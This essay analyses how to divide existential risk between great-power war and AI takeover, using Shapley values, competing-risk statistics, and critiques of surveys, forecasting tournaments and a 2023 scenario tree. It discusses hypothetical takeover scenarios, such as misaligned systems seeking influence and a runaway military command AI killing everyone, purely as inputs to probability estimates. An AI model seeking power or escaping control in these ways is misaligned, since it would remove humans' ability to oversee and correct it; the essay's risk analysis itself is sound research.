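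The war example has a similar ambiguity. If every takeover that would have happened in peacetime would also happen in a war, war is a but-for cause of 0.7 of the 1.5 points in which both occur. But a war might prevent the peacetime takeovers by destroying chip factories, and then cause different ones by making governments reckless. War would then be a but-for cause of all 1.5 points. Preventing war would still lower the total by 1.04 points, because some of the takeovers it had blocked would then happen. We can therefore know how much preventing war would help without knowing how many of the mixed catastrophes war caused.

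### Dividing the overlap between causes

One way to make the shares add up is to remove the causes one at a time. If we remove war first, the risk falls by 1.04 points, and removing takeover then eliminates the remaining 4. If we remove takeover first, the risk falls by 4.64 points, which leaves 0.4 for war. The shares add up to 5.04 in either order, but each cause gets a larger share when we remove it first.

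Ferguson and colleagues recommend averaging over all the possible orders, since the choice of order may be arbitrary. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For the example, it gives

war: (1.04 + 0.4)/2 = 0.72 points

takeover: (4.64 + 4)/2 = 4.32 points

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes a similar case for dividing credit among people who achieve something together. Someone's impact is usually measured as the value of the world with them minus its value without them. This can give strange results when several people are involved, much as the risk removed by preventing war and the risk removed by preventing takeovers seem to add up to more than the total risk. Shapley values avoid this problem, so they appeal to anyone who has to divide a fixed budget or a fixed amount of blame.

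But the 0.72 depends on several arbitrary choices, including the equal split. War would add 0.4 points if takeovers were impossible, and takeovers would add 4 if wars were impossible. The other 0.64 arises only when both can happen, and the Shapley value gives each cause half of it. *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors* (Price and MacNicoll, 2015) shows that the Shapley value divides such interactions equally for attributable risk more generally. It also discusses weights proportional to each cause's own risk, which would reduce war's share here to 0.46 points and raise takeover's to 4.58.

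We could also choose an order instead of averaging. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the total according to a sequence of effects, which makes sense when one cause leads to the next. If war always came first, we could give it the full 1.04 points and leave 4 for takeover. But a misaligned AI might also start a war, which would reverse the natural order.

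The Shapley value also depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose we replace takeover with two causes it requires, a misaligned system and a decision to deploy that system. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives war 0.61 points instead of 0.72. The danger of war is the same, but its share falls because we described takeover in more detail.

Rothman and Greenland think some effects can't reasonably be divided among their causes. Certain chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, since only one breed develops it. A farmer who keeps only that breed and varies the feed will think the trait comes from diet. Each farmer has noticed only the cause that varies on his own farm.

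Epidemiologists can also report the interactions separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* starts from five risk factors whose shares of deaths from oesophageal cancer add up to 115.8%. It then reassigns about 42% of the deaths to the factors acting separately, 33% to combinations of them and 25% to other causes. In the war example, this approach would be better than a Shapley split for most purposes. It would show 0.4 points for war, 4 for takeover and 0.64 for the two together, and readers could decide how to treat the last figure. A government that wants to know how much safer it would be without war still needs the 1.04 points obtained by adding the war and joint figures.

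### Humanity can go extinct only once

Overcounting can also happen when each catastrophe has only one cause. If a war kills everyone in 2040, AI can no longer cause the extinction it would otherwise have caused in 2070. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks, because one event prevents the other.

*Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* shows how large the error can be. Patients stop peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, when they die, receive a transplant or move to another kind of dialysis. A common statistical method, applied to each event separately, gave five-year probabilities of 50% for death, 39% for a transplant and 59% for a move, which add up to 148%. The method treated patients who had left for another reason as if they still faced the same risk as patients who had stayed. A method designed for competing risks gave 30%, 26%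 and 32%, which add up to 100% when combined with the 12% who were still alive and on the treatment.

According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, people have interpreted estimates like the higher figures as the probability of an event in an ideal world where competing events don't exist. The lower figures are what *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* calls cumulative incidence, the probability that an event happens by a given time and no competing event has happened by then.

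The same distinction applies to extinction. Imagine that misaligned AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone this century if war doesn't do so first, and that war has a 10% chance if AI doesn't. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%. Adding the two chances gives 40% because it counts twice the 3% of futures in which either danger would have been enough. In those futures, the danger that comes first causes the extinction. If all the danger from war came in the first half of the century and all the danger from AI in the second, war would account for 10 of the 37 percentage points and AI for 27.

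Independence is a strong assumption. If AI would also have killed everyone in every future where war would have, the total risk would be only 30%. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that doctors can't test whether competing risks are independent, because once a patient dies of one cause, no one can observe when the other would have killed them. The same would be true of extinction.

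This correction is small when the risks are low. If war had a 0.4% chance of causing extinction and AI had an independent 4% chance, the correction would be about 0.016 percentage points, roughly a hundredth of the 1.5-point overlap in the earlier example. It matters much more to people who think extinction is likely. For someone who puts the risk at 90% from AI and 50% from war, adding the two would give an impossible 140%. If the two risks are independent, the total is 95%, and eliminating the risk from war would lower it by only five points.

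### Futures that nobody counts

Adding two estimates can also give too low a total. A war specialist might leave out every future with an AI takeover because AI researchers study those, while an AI specialist might leave out every future with a great-power war because war researchers study those. Their estimates would be 0.34% and 3.2%, and the sum would omit the 1.5% risk from futures with both a war and a takeover, which is about 30% of the true risk.

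Cases that involve both risks can be counted twice or missed without anyone noticing, because short headings rarely make clear where such cases belong. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the list of risks in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. It is unclear whether the book's heading for unaligned AI includes AI that people misuse or build to win wars. A reader who combined that list with a separate estimate for war could make either mistake.

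A less obvious version of the error occurs when each specialist assumes the other danger doesn't exist. An AI researcher who assumes peace would estimate the risk of extinction at 4%, and a military analyst who ignores takeovers would estimate it at 0.4%. The sum, 4.4%, is too low because neither estimate includes the takeover risk that war adds. Two competent specialists' estimates for the same hypothetical world can therefore add up to 3.54%, 4.4% or 6.54%, depending on how they interpreted the question.

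## How surveys and forecasters have divided the risk

People who publish estimates of the danger from war or AI rarely say how they classify a future that involves both. A useful test is to ask where each of them would count the extinction in the earlier story, in which an army loses control of a flawed AI command system during a war.

### The 2021 survey of AI researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in June 2021 as the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had occurred.

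Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were war and intentional misuse of AI.

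The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other".

The respondents had already assumed a catastrophe, so this does not mean that war has a 10% chance of ruining humanity's future. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the medians imply a 1% to 1.25% chance of one through war. The chance of extinction through war would be lower still.

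The medians are close together, but individual respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios, so the group as a whole thought misaligned AI was a much more likely cause than war. But Clarke and colleagues had approached these respondents because of their work on AI, and military historians might have answered differently.

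### Which wars count as war

The survey's definition of war, with AI as a but-for cause and deliberate human action as the proximate cause, excludes many catastrophes that most people would call AI-enabled wars:

| What happens | Where it belongs in the survey |
|---|---|
| Two states go to war over AI and deliberately destroy each other with nuclear weapons | War |
| Two automated defence systems turn a false alarm into a nuclear war before anyone can intervene | Probably "other", since nobody chose the attack |
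| An army loses control of its command system, which kills everyone | A misalignment scenario |
| States fight a war they would have fought anyway, and one of them releases a deadly pathogen that AI helped it design | War or misuse |
| States destroy each other in a nuclear war in which AI made no difference | Usually nowhere, since AI didn't cause it |

The pathogen case fits both the misuse and war scenarios, which shows a flaw in their definitions. The misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI, but this war would have occurred anyway, so the case counts as misuse. It also counts as war because people deliberately caused a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.

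Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the survey had limitations, especially over whether the scenarios excluded one another, and asked readers to treat the results with caution. If every respondent's answers added up to 100%, the means would too. The published means add up to at least 103%, which may reflect this problem, although rounding could just about explain the excess.

A reader pointed out another ambiguity in the survey, which defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe in 2050 would technically qualify if an aligned AGI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The survey is therefore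 good evidence that AI researchers in 2020 took AI-enabled war seriously, but weak evidence about how likely it is.

### Deaths from a takeover and deaths from other causes

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He split the 20% into 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as terrorism or a more destructive war.

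The 11% and the 9% can be added because the first covers only futures in which a takeover kills most people, and the second only those in which something else does. If the runaway command system kills them, that future belongs in the 11%, even though a war made the takeover possible. If generals kill them with nuclear weapons, it belongs in the 9%, even if AI helped start the war. Besides war, the 9% covers terrorism and anything else that might kill most people during a period of very rapid change.

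The 9% isn't an estimate of extinction either, because Christiano explained that by "most humans" he meant more than half, which could leave about 4 billion people alive. But in the same post he used the 9% as an "additional extinction probability", and when a reader asked about the wording, he admitted he had been imprecise.

Christiano's broadest figure is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. He reached it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. This sum is less secure than the sum of 11% and 9% because the first two categories can overlap. If a war killed most people and an AI then took power over the survivors, that future would belong in the 22% because it includes a takeover, but it would also seem to belong in the 9% because the war caused the deaths.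 Christiano probably meant to exclude such futures from the 9%, but his definition doesn't do so.

Any double counting here is small compared with his uncertainty. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. He also said he wouldn't describe deaths as "from AI" if AI sped up the world and some other technology then killed people. In the 2021 survey, the same deaths could easily count as due to AI.

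Someone replying to the post gave similar odds of a takeover but was more sceptical of the other dangers. This person set aside a 33% chance that events would fit none of the usual categories. Within the remaining 67%, misuse of AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If it didn't, there was a 40% chance that AI would take over before people had solved alignment. The reply's totals fit this calculation:

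takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%

misuse: 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7%

The risks from misuse and takeover add up to 31%. No future is counted twice, because the takeover figure covers only futures in which misuse has not already caused a catastrophe. Christiano's equivalent of the 7% is 24%, the sum of his 9% and 15% estimates.

According to the reply, the world is very robust, and derailing it would take active effort. This is persuasive about extinction, because many people would probably survive even a nuclear winter. Christiano largely agreed, but thought the world was much less robust against takeover and other permanent failures. A dystopia could ruin humanity's prospects without reaching every remote island, so the disagreement is mostly about catastrophes that leave people alive.

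### War as a risk factor and as a direct cause

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor for other existential risks rather than a separate risk. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 0.1% from nuclear war, and one in six in total, as the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report in a comparison of forecasts.

Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war probably leaves out most of the danger from great-power war. If lasting peace between the great powers lowered his AI figure only from 10% to 9.9%, it would remove as much risk as eliminating nuclear war. Ord's approach also avoids having to choose between AI and war when classifying the runaway command system. It counts as an AI catastrophe, and war is one of the factors that made it likely. But Ord's list doesn't show how much risk war adds.

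80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people who want to work on the problem, estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. It also puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, so it treats nearly all such wars as survivable.

The top of the range starts from Braumoeller's statistical model of past wars. If 50 wars occur over the next 100 years, the model implies a 1.5% chance that one of them kills everyone. 80,000 Hours lowers this to 1% because it thinks leaders would have overwhelming reasons to stop before a war went that far.

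The bottom comes from adding up weapons. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and the guide attributes half of that, 0.005%, to escalation in a major conflict. It then assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies each contribute about the same amount:

5 × 0.005% = 0.025%

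That puts the chance of an extinction-level war between 0.025% and 1%. The guide doubles both figures to include wars that leave survivors but permanently damage humanity's future, on the guess that this risk is about as large as the risk of extinction.

The AI share of this estimate was therefore copied from the nuclear share, not worked out from anything known about AI. Adding the five figures also assumes that the headings barely overlap, which is doubtful because a war that used both nuclear and biological weapons would fit under two of them. These problems matter less than they would in a more precise estimate, since the top of the range is 40 times the bottom.

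The runaway command system is also hard to classify. 80,000 Hours includes AI among the ways that war could directly cause a catastrophe. It leaves out indirect effects, giving the example of a breakdown in international coordination that makes someone more likely to deploy a dangerous AI by accident. An army that deploys a flawed system during a war fits both the direct and indirect categories.

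Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours admitted a related ambiguity in an online discussion of how large wars can get. Koehler had taken the risk from conflict to mean what was left after subtracting AI, biological and nuclear weapons, which the organisation covers separately, but conceded that readers couldn't have known this. Koehler also thought AI used as a weapon should perhaps count under great-power conflict, because the organisation's material on AI said little about it. Another participant replied that these risks would be hard to separate, since better relations between the United States and China would reduce all of them. That is a good reason to report the total benefit of peace as well as a figure for each weapon.

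### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events in the near future. The superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as the institute and Hadshar report them, were:

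| Cause | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause mass death, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% of AI catastrophes, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. Still, one would expect this pattern if an enemy sometimes hunted the survivors of an AI catastrophe but not those of a nuclear war. In their written arguments against extinction from AI, forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that killing them would take a lot of resources.

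The experts were more worried. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Experts on nuclear risk gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These figures come from different groups of specialists, so adding them together doesn't give either group's estimate of the combined risk.

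"Extinction" in the AI question included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so the figures may include some futures in which humanity recovers.

The tournament had an unusually explicit rule for attributing deaths. In the question about nuclear catastrophe, nuclear weapons counted as the cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the weapons' substantial involvement in the year before. The organisers called this a "proximate cause" test, though it is a but-for test. Deaths in a nuclear winter would also count.

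If forecasters applied the same rule to extinction, the category for a mixed scenario depends on the weapon and the timing. A misaligned AI that wiped out humanity with nuclear missiles would count under nuclear weapons, and presumably also under AI, since the AI question asked whether AI would "cause" extinction. An AI command system that killed everyone with drones would count only under AI. An AI that killed everyone five years after a nuclear war would also count only under AI, even if a desperate government had built it because of the war. The nuclear category would include nuclear terrorism but not a great-power war fought only with pathogens.

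The organisers also asked for the total risk, which avoids double counting because forecasters don't have to sort futures by cause. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters other than disease add up to about 0.47%. Other dangers might explain part of the gap, but the medians for each cause often don't add up to the median total, even when each forecaster's own answers do. If three people put the risk from AI at 0%, 0% and 3%, and the risk from nuclear weapons at 0%, 3% and 0%, both medians are zero. Their totals are 0%, 3% and 3%, so the median total is 3%. The gap therefore can't show how much overlap the forecasters expected.

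After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%. The same group had put extinction caused by AI at 0.225% without that assumption. The new question didn't mention a cause, so taken literally, it also covered a war over AGI fought entirely by humans. But 1% was also the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes whether or not AGI arrived, so they probably answered as if the question were only about AI. That would leave out many of the wars that AGI might provoke.

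### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Someone who now thinks AGI is likely within a decade should give more weight to the superforecasters' estimate for a world with AGI than to the original 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as AI progress, nuclear weapons and renewable energy (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. That removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk,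 but it doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates are right, since predicting a benchmark score two years ahead is very different from predicting human extinction.

The wording of a question can matter far more than its attribution rule. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already formed views. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

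The choice of participants matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so two people's figures for war may differ partly because one person is more pessimistic in general.

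Discussion during the tournament did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Double counting raised the total by about 30% in the earlier worked example, so correcting for it would do very little to settle this disagreement.

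Publicly stated p(doom) estimates are even harder to use. Axios noted in September 2026 that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. When people give only a percentage, it is also unclear whether they are counting a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

### Which figures can be compared

The estimates differ both in the outcome they cover and in what happens to the runaway command system:

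| Estimate | Outcome | Where the command system counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | Existential catastrophe, assumed to be due to AI | A misalignment scenario |
| Christiano | Death of more than half of humanity | Takeover |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | AI, with war as a risk factor |
| 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century | Unclear |
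| Tournament, nuclear weapons | Extinction by 2100 | Here only if nuclear weapons were a but-for cause within the previous year |
| Tournament, AI | Extinction by 2100 | Here, whatever weapon it used |

The superforecasters' estimates of 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons give the best comparison between the two kinds of danger, because the same group estimated both for the same date. Christiano's 11% and 9% can also be compared with each other, but only as estimates of mass death. The survey's percentages for its scenarios can be compared with each other but not with the other estimates, because respondents assumed a catastrophe and estimated each scenario's share of it.

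The tournament's 0.074% falls within the 0.025% to 1% that 80,000 Hours gives for an extinction-level war, but this is weak agreement because the range is so wide. The estimates also cover different risks, since the tournament's figure includes nuclear terrorism and the 80,000 Hours range includes wars fought with non-nuclear weapons.

None of these figures gives the chance of extinction involving both a great-power war and an AI takeover, or how much a war would raise the chance of a takeover. Without at least one of those numbers, nobody can work out from these estimates how much the two risks overlap.

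## A scenario tree worked through

A scenario tree can include the overlap between war and takeover that published estimates leave out. It splits the future into mutually exclusive branches and gives each one a probability that depends on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the scenario weight of its end point. The probabilities at each split must add up to 100%, as they do in the tree of existential dangers in *We made a map of the doom debate*.

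*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, contains a detailed tree of AI catastrophes. It concludes that catastrophes in which humans keep control of AI pose about as much existential risk as those in which they lose it. If that is right, AI-enabled war deserves much more attention, because armies might fight one with AI they still control.

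### The starting figure

The tree divides up catastrophes involving AGI, so it first needs a probability for all of them together. The post took two forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In May 2023, forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. If such a catastrophe occurred, they gave a 46% chance that it would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying these gives

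0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 17%

The contest asked about a world in which AGI arrives by 2070. The post put the chance of that at 65%, based on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and divided:

0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 26%

This division is correct only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a future where AGI arrives by 2070. If a tenth of them happened in other futures, such as ones where AGI arrived in 2080, the answer would be about 24%. The inputs also come from different people, and if the Metaculus forecasters thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, dividing their 17% by 0.9 would give only 19%.

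The forecasts themselves are a bigger problem. Metaculus also produces a forecast that gives more weight to people with good track records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reported in September 2023 that this forecast put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16%, about a third of the post's 17%. Dividing 6.16% by 0.65 gives a starting figure of 9.5% instead of 26%.

The ordinary forecasts have fallen too. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), AI's forecast share of global catastrophes was down to 28% (range 13% to 54%) by November 2025 and 25% by June 2026. The tree's later results are all proportional to the starting figure, so halving it would halve them, but it wouldn't change the ratio of catastrophes with loss of control to those without.

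### Eight paths to a catastrophe

The tree then splits these catastrophes by four characteristics. Competition is intense if companies or states spend more than a year trying to win whatever the consequences. Takeoff is fast if AI moves quickly from AGI to a level at which nobody could defeat it. The outcome is unipolar if the leading system reaches that level before a second system reaches AGI, and multipolar if several AGIs exist at once. The fourth characteristic is whether the AI is aligned or misaligned.

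The post puts the chance of intense competition at 60%. Takeoff is fast half the time under intense competition and 30% of the time under mild competition. The chance of a unipolar outcome depends on both. For example, it is 60% after intense competition and a fast takeoff, so that path has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18%. The same multiplication for the other paths gives:

| Competition | Takeoff | Leading AI systems | Weight | Chance that the AI is misaligned |
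|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Fast | One | 18% | 70% |
| Intense | Fast | Several | 12% | 80% |
| Intense | Slow | One | 9% | 60% |
| Intense | Slow | Several | 21% | 65% |
| Mild | Fast | One | 9% | 65% |
| Mild | Fast | Several | 3% | 70% |
| Mild | Slow | One | 14% | 50% |
| Mild | Slow | Several | 14% | 55% |

The weights add up to 100%. The alignment split turns the eight paths into 16 end points, which range from 0.9% to nearly 14%.

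These percentages apply only to futures with an AI catastrophe, but the post seems to base its 60% for intense competition partly on evidence about all futures. That evidence includes American limits on chip sales to China and the small gaps between leading AI models, which bear on how hard companies and states will compete whether or not a catastrophe follows. If 60% of all futures had intense competition, and such competition doubled the risk of catastrophe, 75% of catastrophes would happen under intense competition. The 60% is therefore probably too low as a share of futures with a catastrophe.

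### From 26% to 5.7% and 6.0%

For each end point, the post estimates the share of catastrophes that involve a loss of control. The estimated share is as low as 1% when competition is mild, takeoff is slow and a single AI is aligned. It rises to 70% when competition is intense, takeoff is fast and several AIs are misaligned. In that case, people using AI they still controlled would cause the other 30%.

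Multiplying each of the 16 shares by its end point's weight and adding the results puts loss of control at 35% of AI catastrophes. A simple average gives 29%, but it counts an end point with a weight of 0.9% as much as one with a weight of nearly 14%.

The weighted figure is higher mainly because the end points with misaligned AI, which make up half of the total, hold 64% of the weight. If alignment alone mattered, average loss-of-control shares of about 51% for misaligned AI and 7% for aligned AI would produce both the unweighted 29% and the weighted 35%.

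The last step estimates how many catastrophes humanity would never recover from. The post's results are 22% of all AI catastrophes for unrecoverable ones with loss of control and 23% for unrecoverable ones without it. Loss of control is the less common kind of catastrophe but the harder one to recover from: these results mean that about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the others. Multiplying by the starting figure gives the existential risk:

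loss of control: 0.22 × 26% ≈ 5.7%

other AI catastrophes: 0.23 × 26% ≈ 6.0%

Both figures assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplied by the post's 65% chance of that, they contribute about 3.7% and 3.9% to the overall risk.

The near-equality of the two results depends heavily on the share of catastrophes without loss of control that are unrecoverable. In the post, this share ranges from 20% to 55%, depending on the end point. An average of 20% would lower the 6.0% to 3.4%, and an average of 55% would raise it to 9.3%. The post is therefore fairly good evidence that catastrophes under human control deserve attention, but it gives little support to the claim that they are about as large a risk as loss of control.

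### Errors in the arithmetic and the categories

The post's summary table doesn't match the probabilities in its scenario tree. The table puts fast takeoff at 40% and unipolar outcomes at 54%, but weighting each branch by its probability gives 42% and 50%. The table probably uses unweighted averages. The chances of fast takeoff are 50% under intense competition and 30% under mild competition, which average 40%, and the four chances of a unipolar outcome (60%, 30%, 75% and 50%) average 54%. The table's 64% for misaligned AI is correct only because the weighted and unweighted averages happen to be almost the same.

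This mistake doesn't seem to affect the later steps, which use the end-point weights and not the summary. But it is the same mistake that the post avoids when it moves from 29% to 35%.

The post also describes its total existential risk of 11.7% as reassuringly close to a Metaculus figure of 12%. It got the 12% by multiplying the 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by a 68% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. But the 12% covers all futures, while the 11.7% covers only those with AGI by 2070. On the same basis, the Metaculus figure would be 0.26 × 0.68 ≈ 18%. Later forecasts also gave a lower chance that a catastrophe would kill that many people, and Metaculus at one point showed 30% instead of 68%.

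A more serious problem is that the starting figure of 26% counts only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. The tree divides this figure among dangers that include permanent totalitarian rule and a gradual loss of human values, neither of which has to kill anyone. A dystopia with few deaths can't be part of the 26%, so the post needed a separate starting figure for it. The 5.7% and 6.0% are also estimates of existential risk, not extinction risk.

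### Where the 2023 tree puts war

AI-enabled war appears on both sides of the tree. The post's human-control branch includes nuclear war that AI makes more likely, new weapons of mass destruction, and deliberate escalation, while unintended escalation by automated military systems falls under loss of control. The post also assumes that loss of control covers mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that breaks out because a power-seeking AI has damaged people's ability to tell what is true.

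Each choice is defensible, but together they mean that the 6.0% and 5.7% don't measure the risks from war and takeover, respectively. The Center on Long-Term Risk places both automated command and nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring under war. If a fifth of the post's 5.7% came from automated escalation, for example, counting that share as war would change the headline comparison to 7.1% for war and 4.6% for takeover, even though no estimate of danger had changed.

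The starting figure may also not have included AI-aided nuclear war. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the Metaculus definition of an AI catastrophe as one "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A nuclear war in which AI merely gave a general bad advice would probably not meet this definition. The question's title also uses the term "failure-mode", which is an odd description of a weapon that works as its owner intends. The series has a separate question about nuclear war, to which Metaculus forecasters attributed 22% of global catastrophes, so they had an obvious alternative category for such a war.

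None of this is conclusive. If an automated system launched the missiles, a forecaster could reasonably say that the war resulted principally from deploying it. A different Metaculus question, about AI reducing the population below 5,000, uses a but-for rule that would count many more AI-aided wars. The 46% probably excluded most nuclear wars in which AI only helped, but individual forecasters may have drawn the line in different places.

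If they did exclude such wars, the tree assigns part of the 26% to a danger that the 26% doesn't cover. Suppose AI-aided nuclear war makes up half of the tree's catastrophes without loss of control. Removing it and sharing the 26% among the remaining catastrophes would raise the existential risk from loss of control from 5.7% to about 8.5%. The risk from AI-aided nuclear war would then have to be estimated separately and added. The post may therefore have understated both the risk from loss of control and the total risk by including war in a figure that excluded it.

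### A tree that splits on war and takeover

Separate forecasts for each cause don't show how much the causes overlap. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay used Metaculus forecasts for each cause to estimate the chance of losing at least 95% of humanity. Adding the causes gave 3.67%, and treating them as independent gave 3.64%. If catastrophes tend to happen together, we should expect more overlap and, with the forecasts for each cause held fixed, a total below 3.64%. Tamay drew the opposite conclusion from that tendency, guessing that 3.67% was closer to the truth. The total can't be lower than 2.6%, the forecast for the largest single cause.

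A tree can replace this guess with a direct question: how likely is a takeover if there is a war? The tree below uses the same invented numbers as the earlier illustration. It splits first on war, then on takeover, then on extinction, and each end point keeps a label for both war and takeover:

| Great-power war | AI takeover | Everyone dies | Scenario weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5% |
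| Yes | Yes | No | 1.5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.34% |
| Yes | No | No | 16.66% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.2% |
| No | Yes | No | 3.2% |
| No | No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | No | 73.6% |

The weights add up to 100%, and the three extinction rows with weights above zero add up to 5.04%. Each row has two labels, so nobody has to decide whether to count the top row under war or AI.

The order of the splits doesn't affect the weights. Splitting on takeover first would give a 9.4% chance of takeover, a 32% chance of war given a takeover and a 19% chance of war otherwise, which produce the same eight end points. The post also reports that changing the order of its splits made little difference.

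### How much depends on takeover risk during a war

The least certain number in this tree may be the 15% chance of a takeover if there is a war. Changing it while keeping everything else the same gives:

| Chance of takeover if there is a war | Extinction with war and takeover | Extinction with war alone | Total extinction risk | War's net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.40% | 0.38% | 3.98% | −0.02 points |
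| 8% | 0.80% | 0.37% | 4.37% | 0.37 points |
| 15% | 1.50% | 0.34% | 5.04% | 1.04 points |
| 30% | 3.00% | 0.28% | 6.48% | 2.48 points |

The last column compares the total with the 4% extinction risk that would remain if war were impossible. At 8%, war has no effect on the chance of a takeover, so it adds risk only through the people it kills directly. At 30%, its contribution is almost seven times larger, even though the war directly kills no more people.

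In the top row, war halves the chance of a takeover, perhaps by destroying chip factories, and this slightly outweighs the extra danger from the fighting. War stops adding to extinction risk in this example only when it cuts the chance of a takeover almost in half, to about 4.2%. Even then, welcoming war would be monstrous, because humanity survives nearly all of the wars in the tree, but those wars could still kill billions of people.

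The other inputs affect war's contribution less than one might expect. If a war without a takeover had no chance of killing everyone, instead of a 2% chance, war would still contribute 0.7 points. With a 10% chance, it would contribute 2.4 points. Someone convinced that nuclear war can't cause extinction by itself could still think war adds a lot of extinction risk, if it makes takeovers more likely.

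War's contribution also depends on the chance that a takeover kills everyone. It is 0.48 points if that chance is 10% and 1.6 points if it is 90%. One reason to keep takeover and extinction as separate splits is that two people could agree about how war affects AI and still disagree by a factor of three about how much extinction risk war adds.

### What a tree cannot fix

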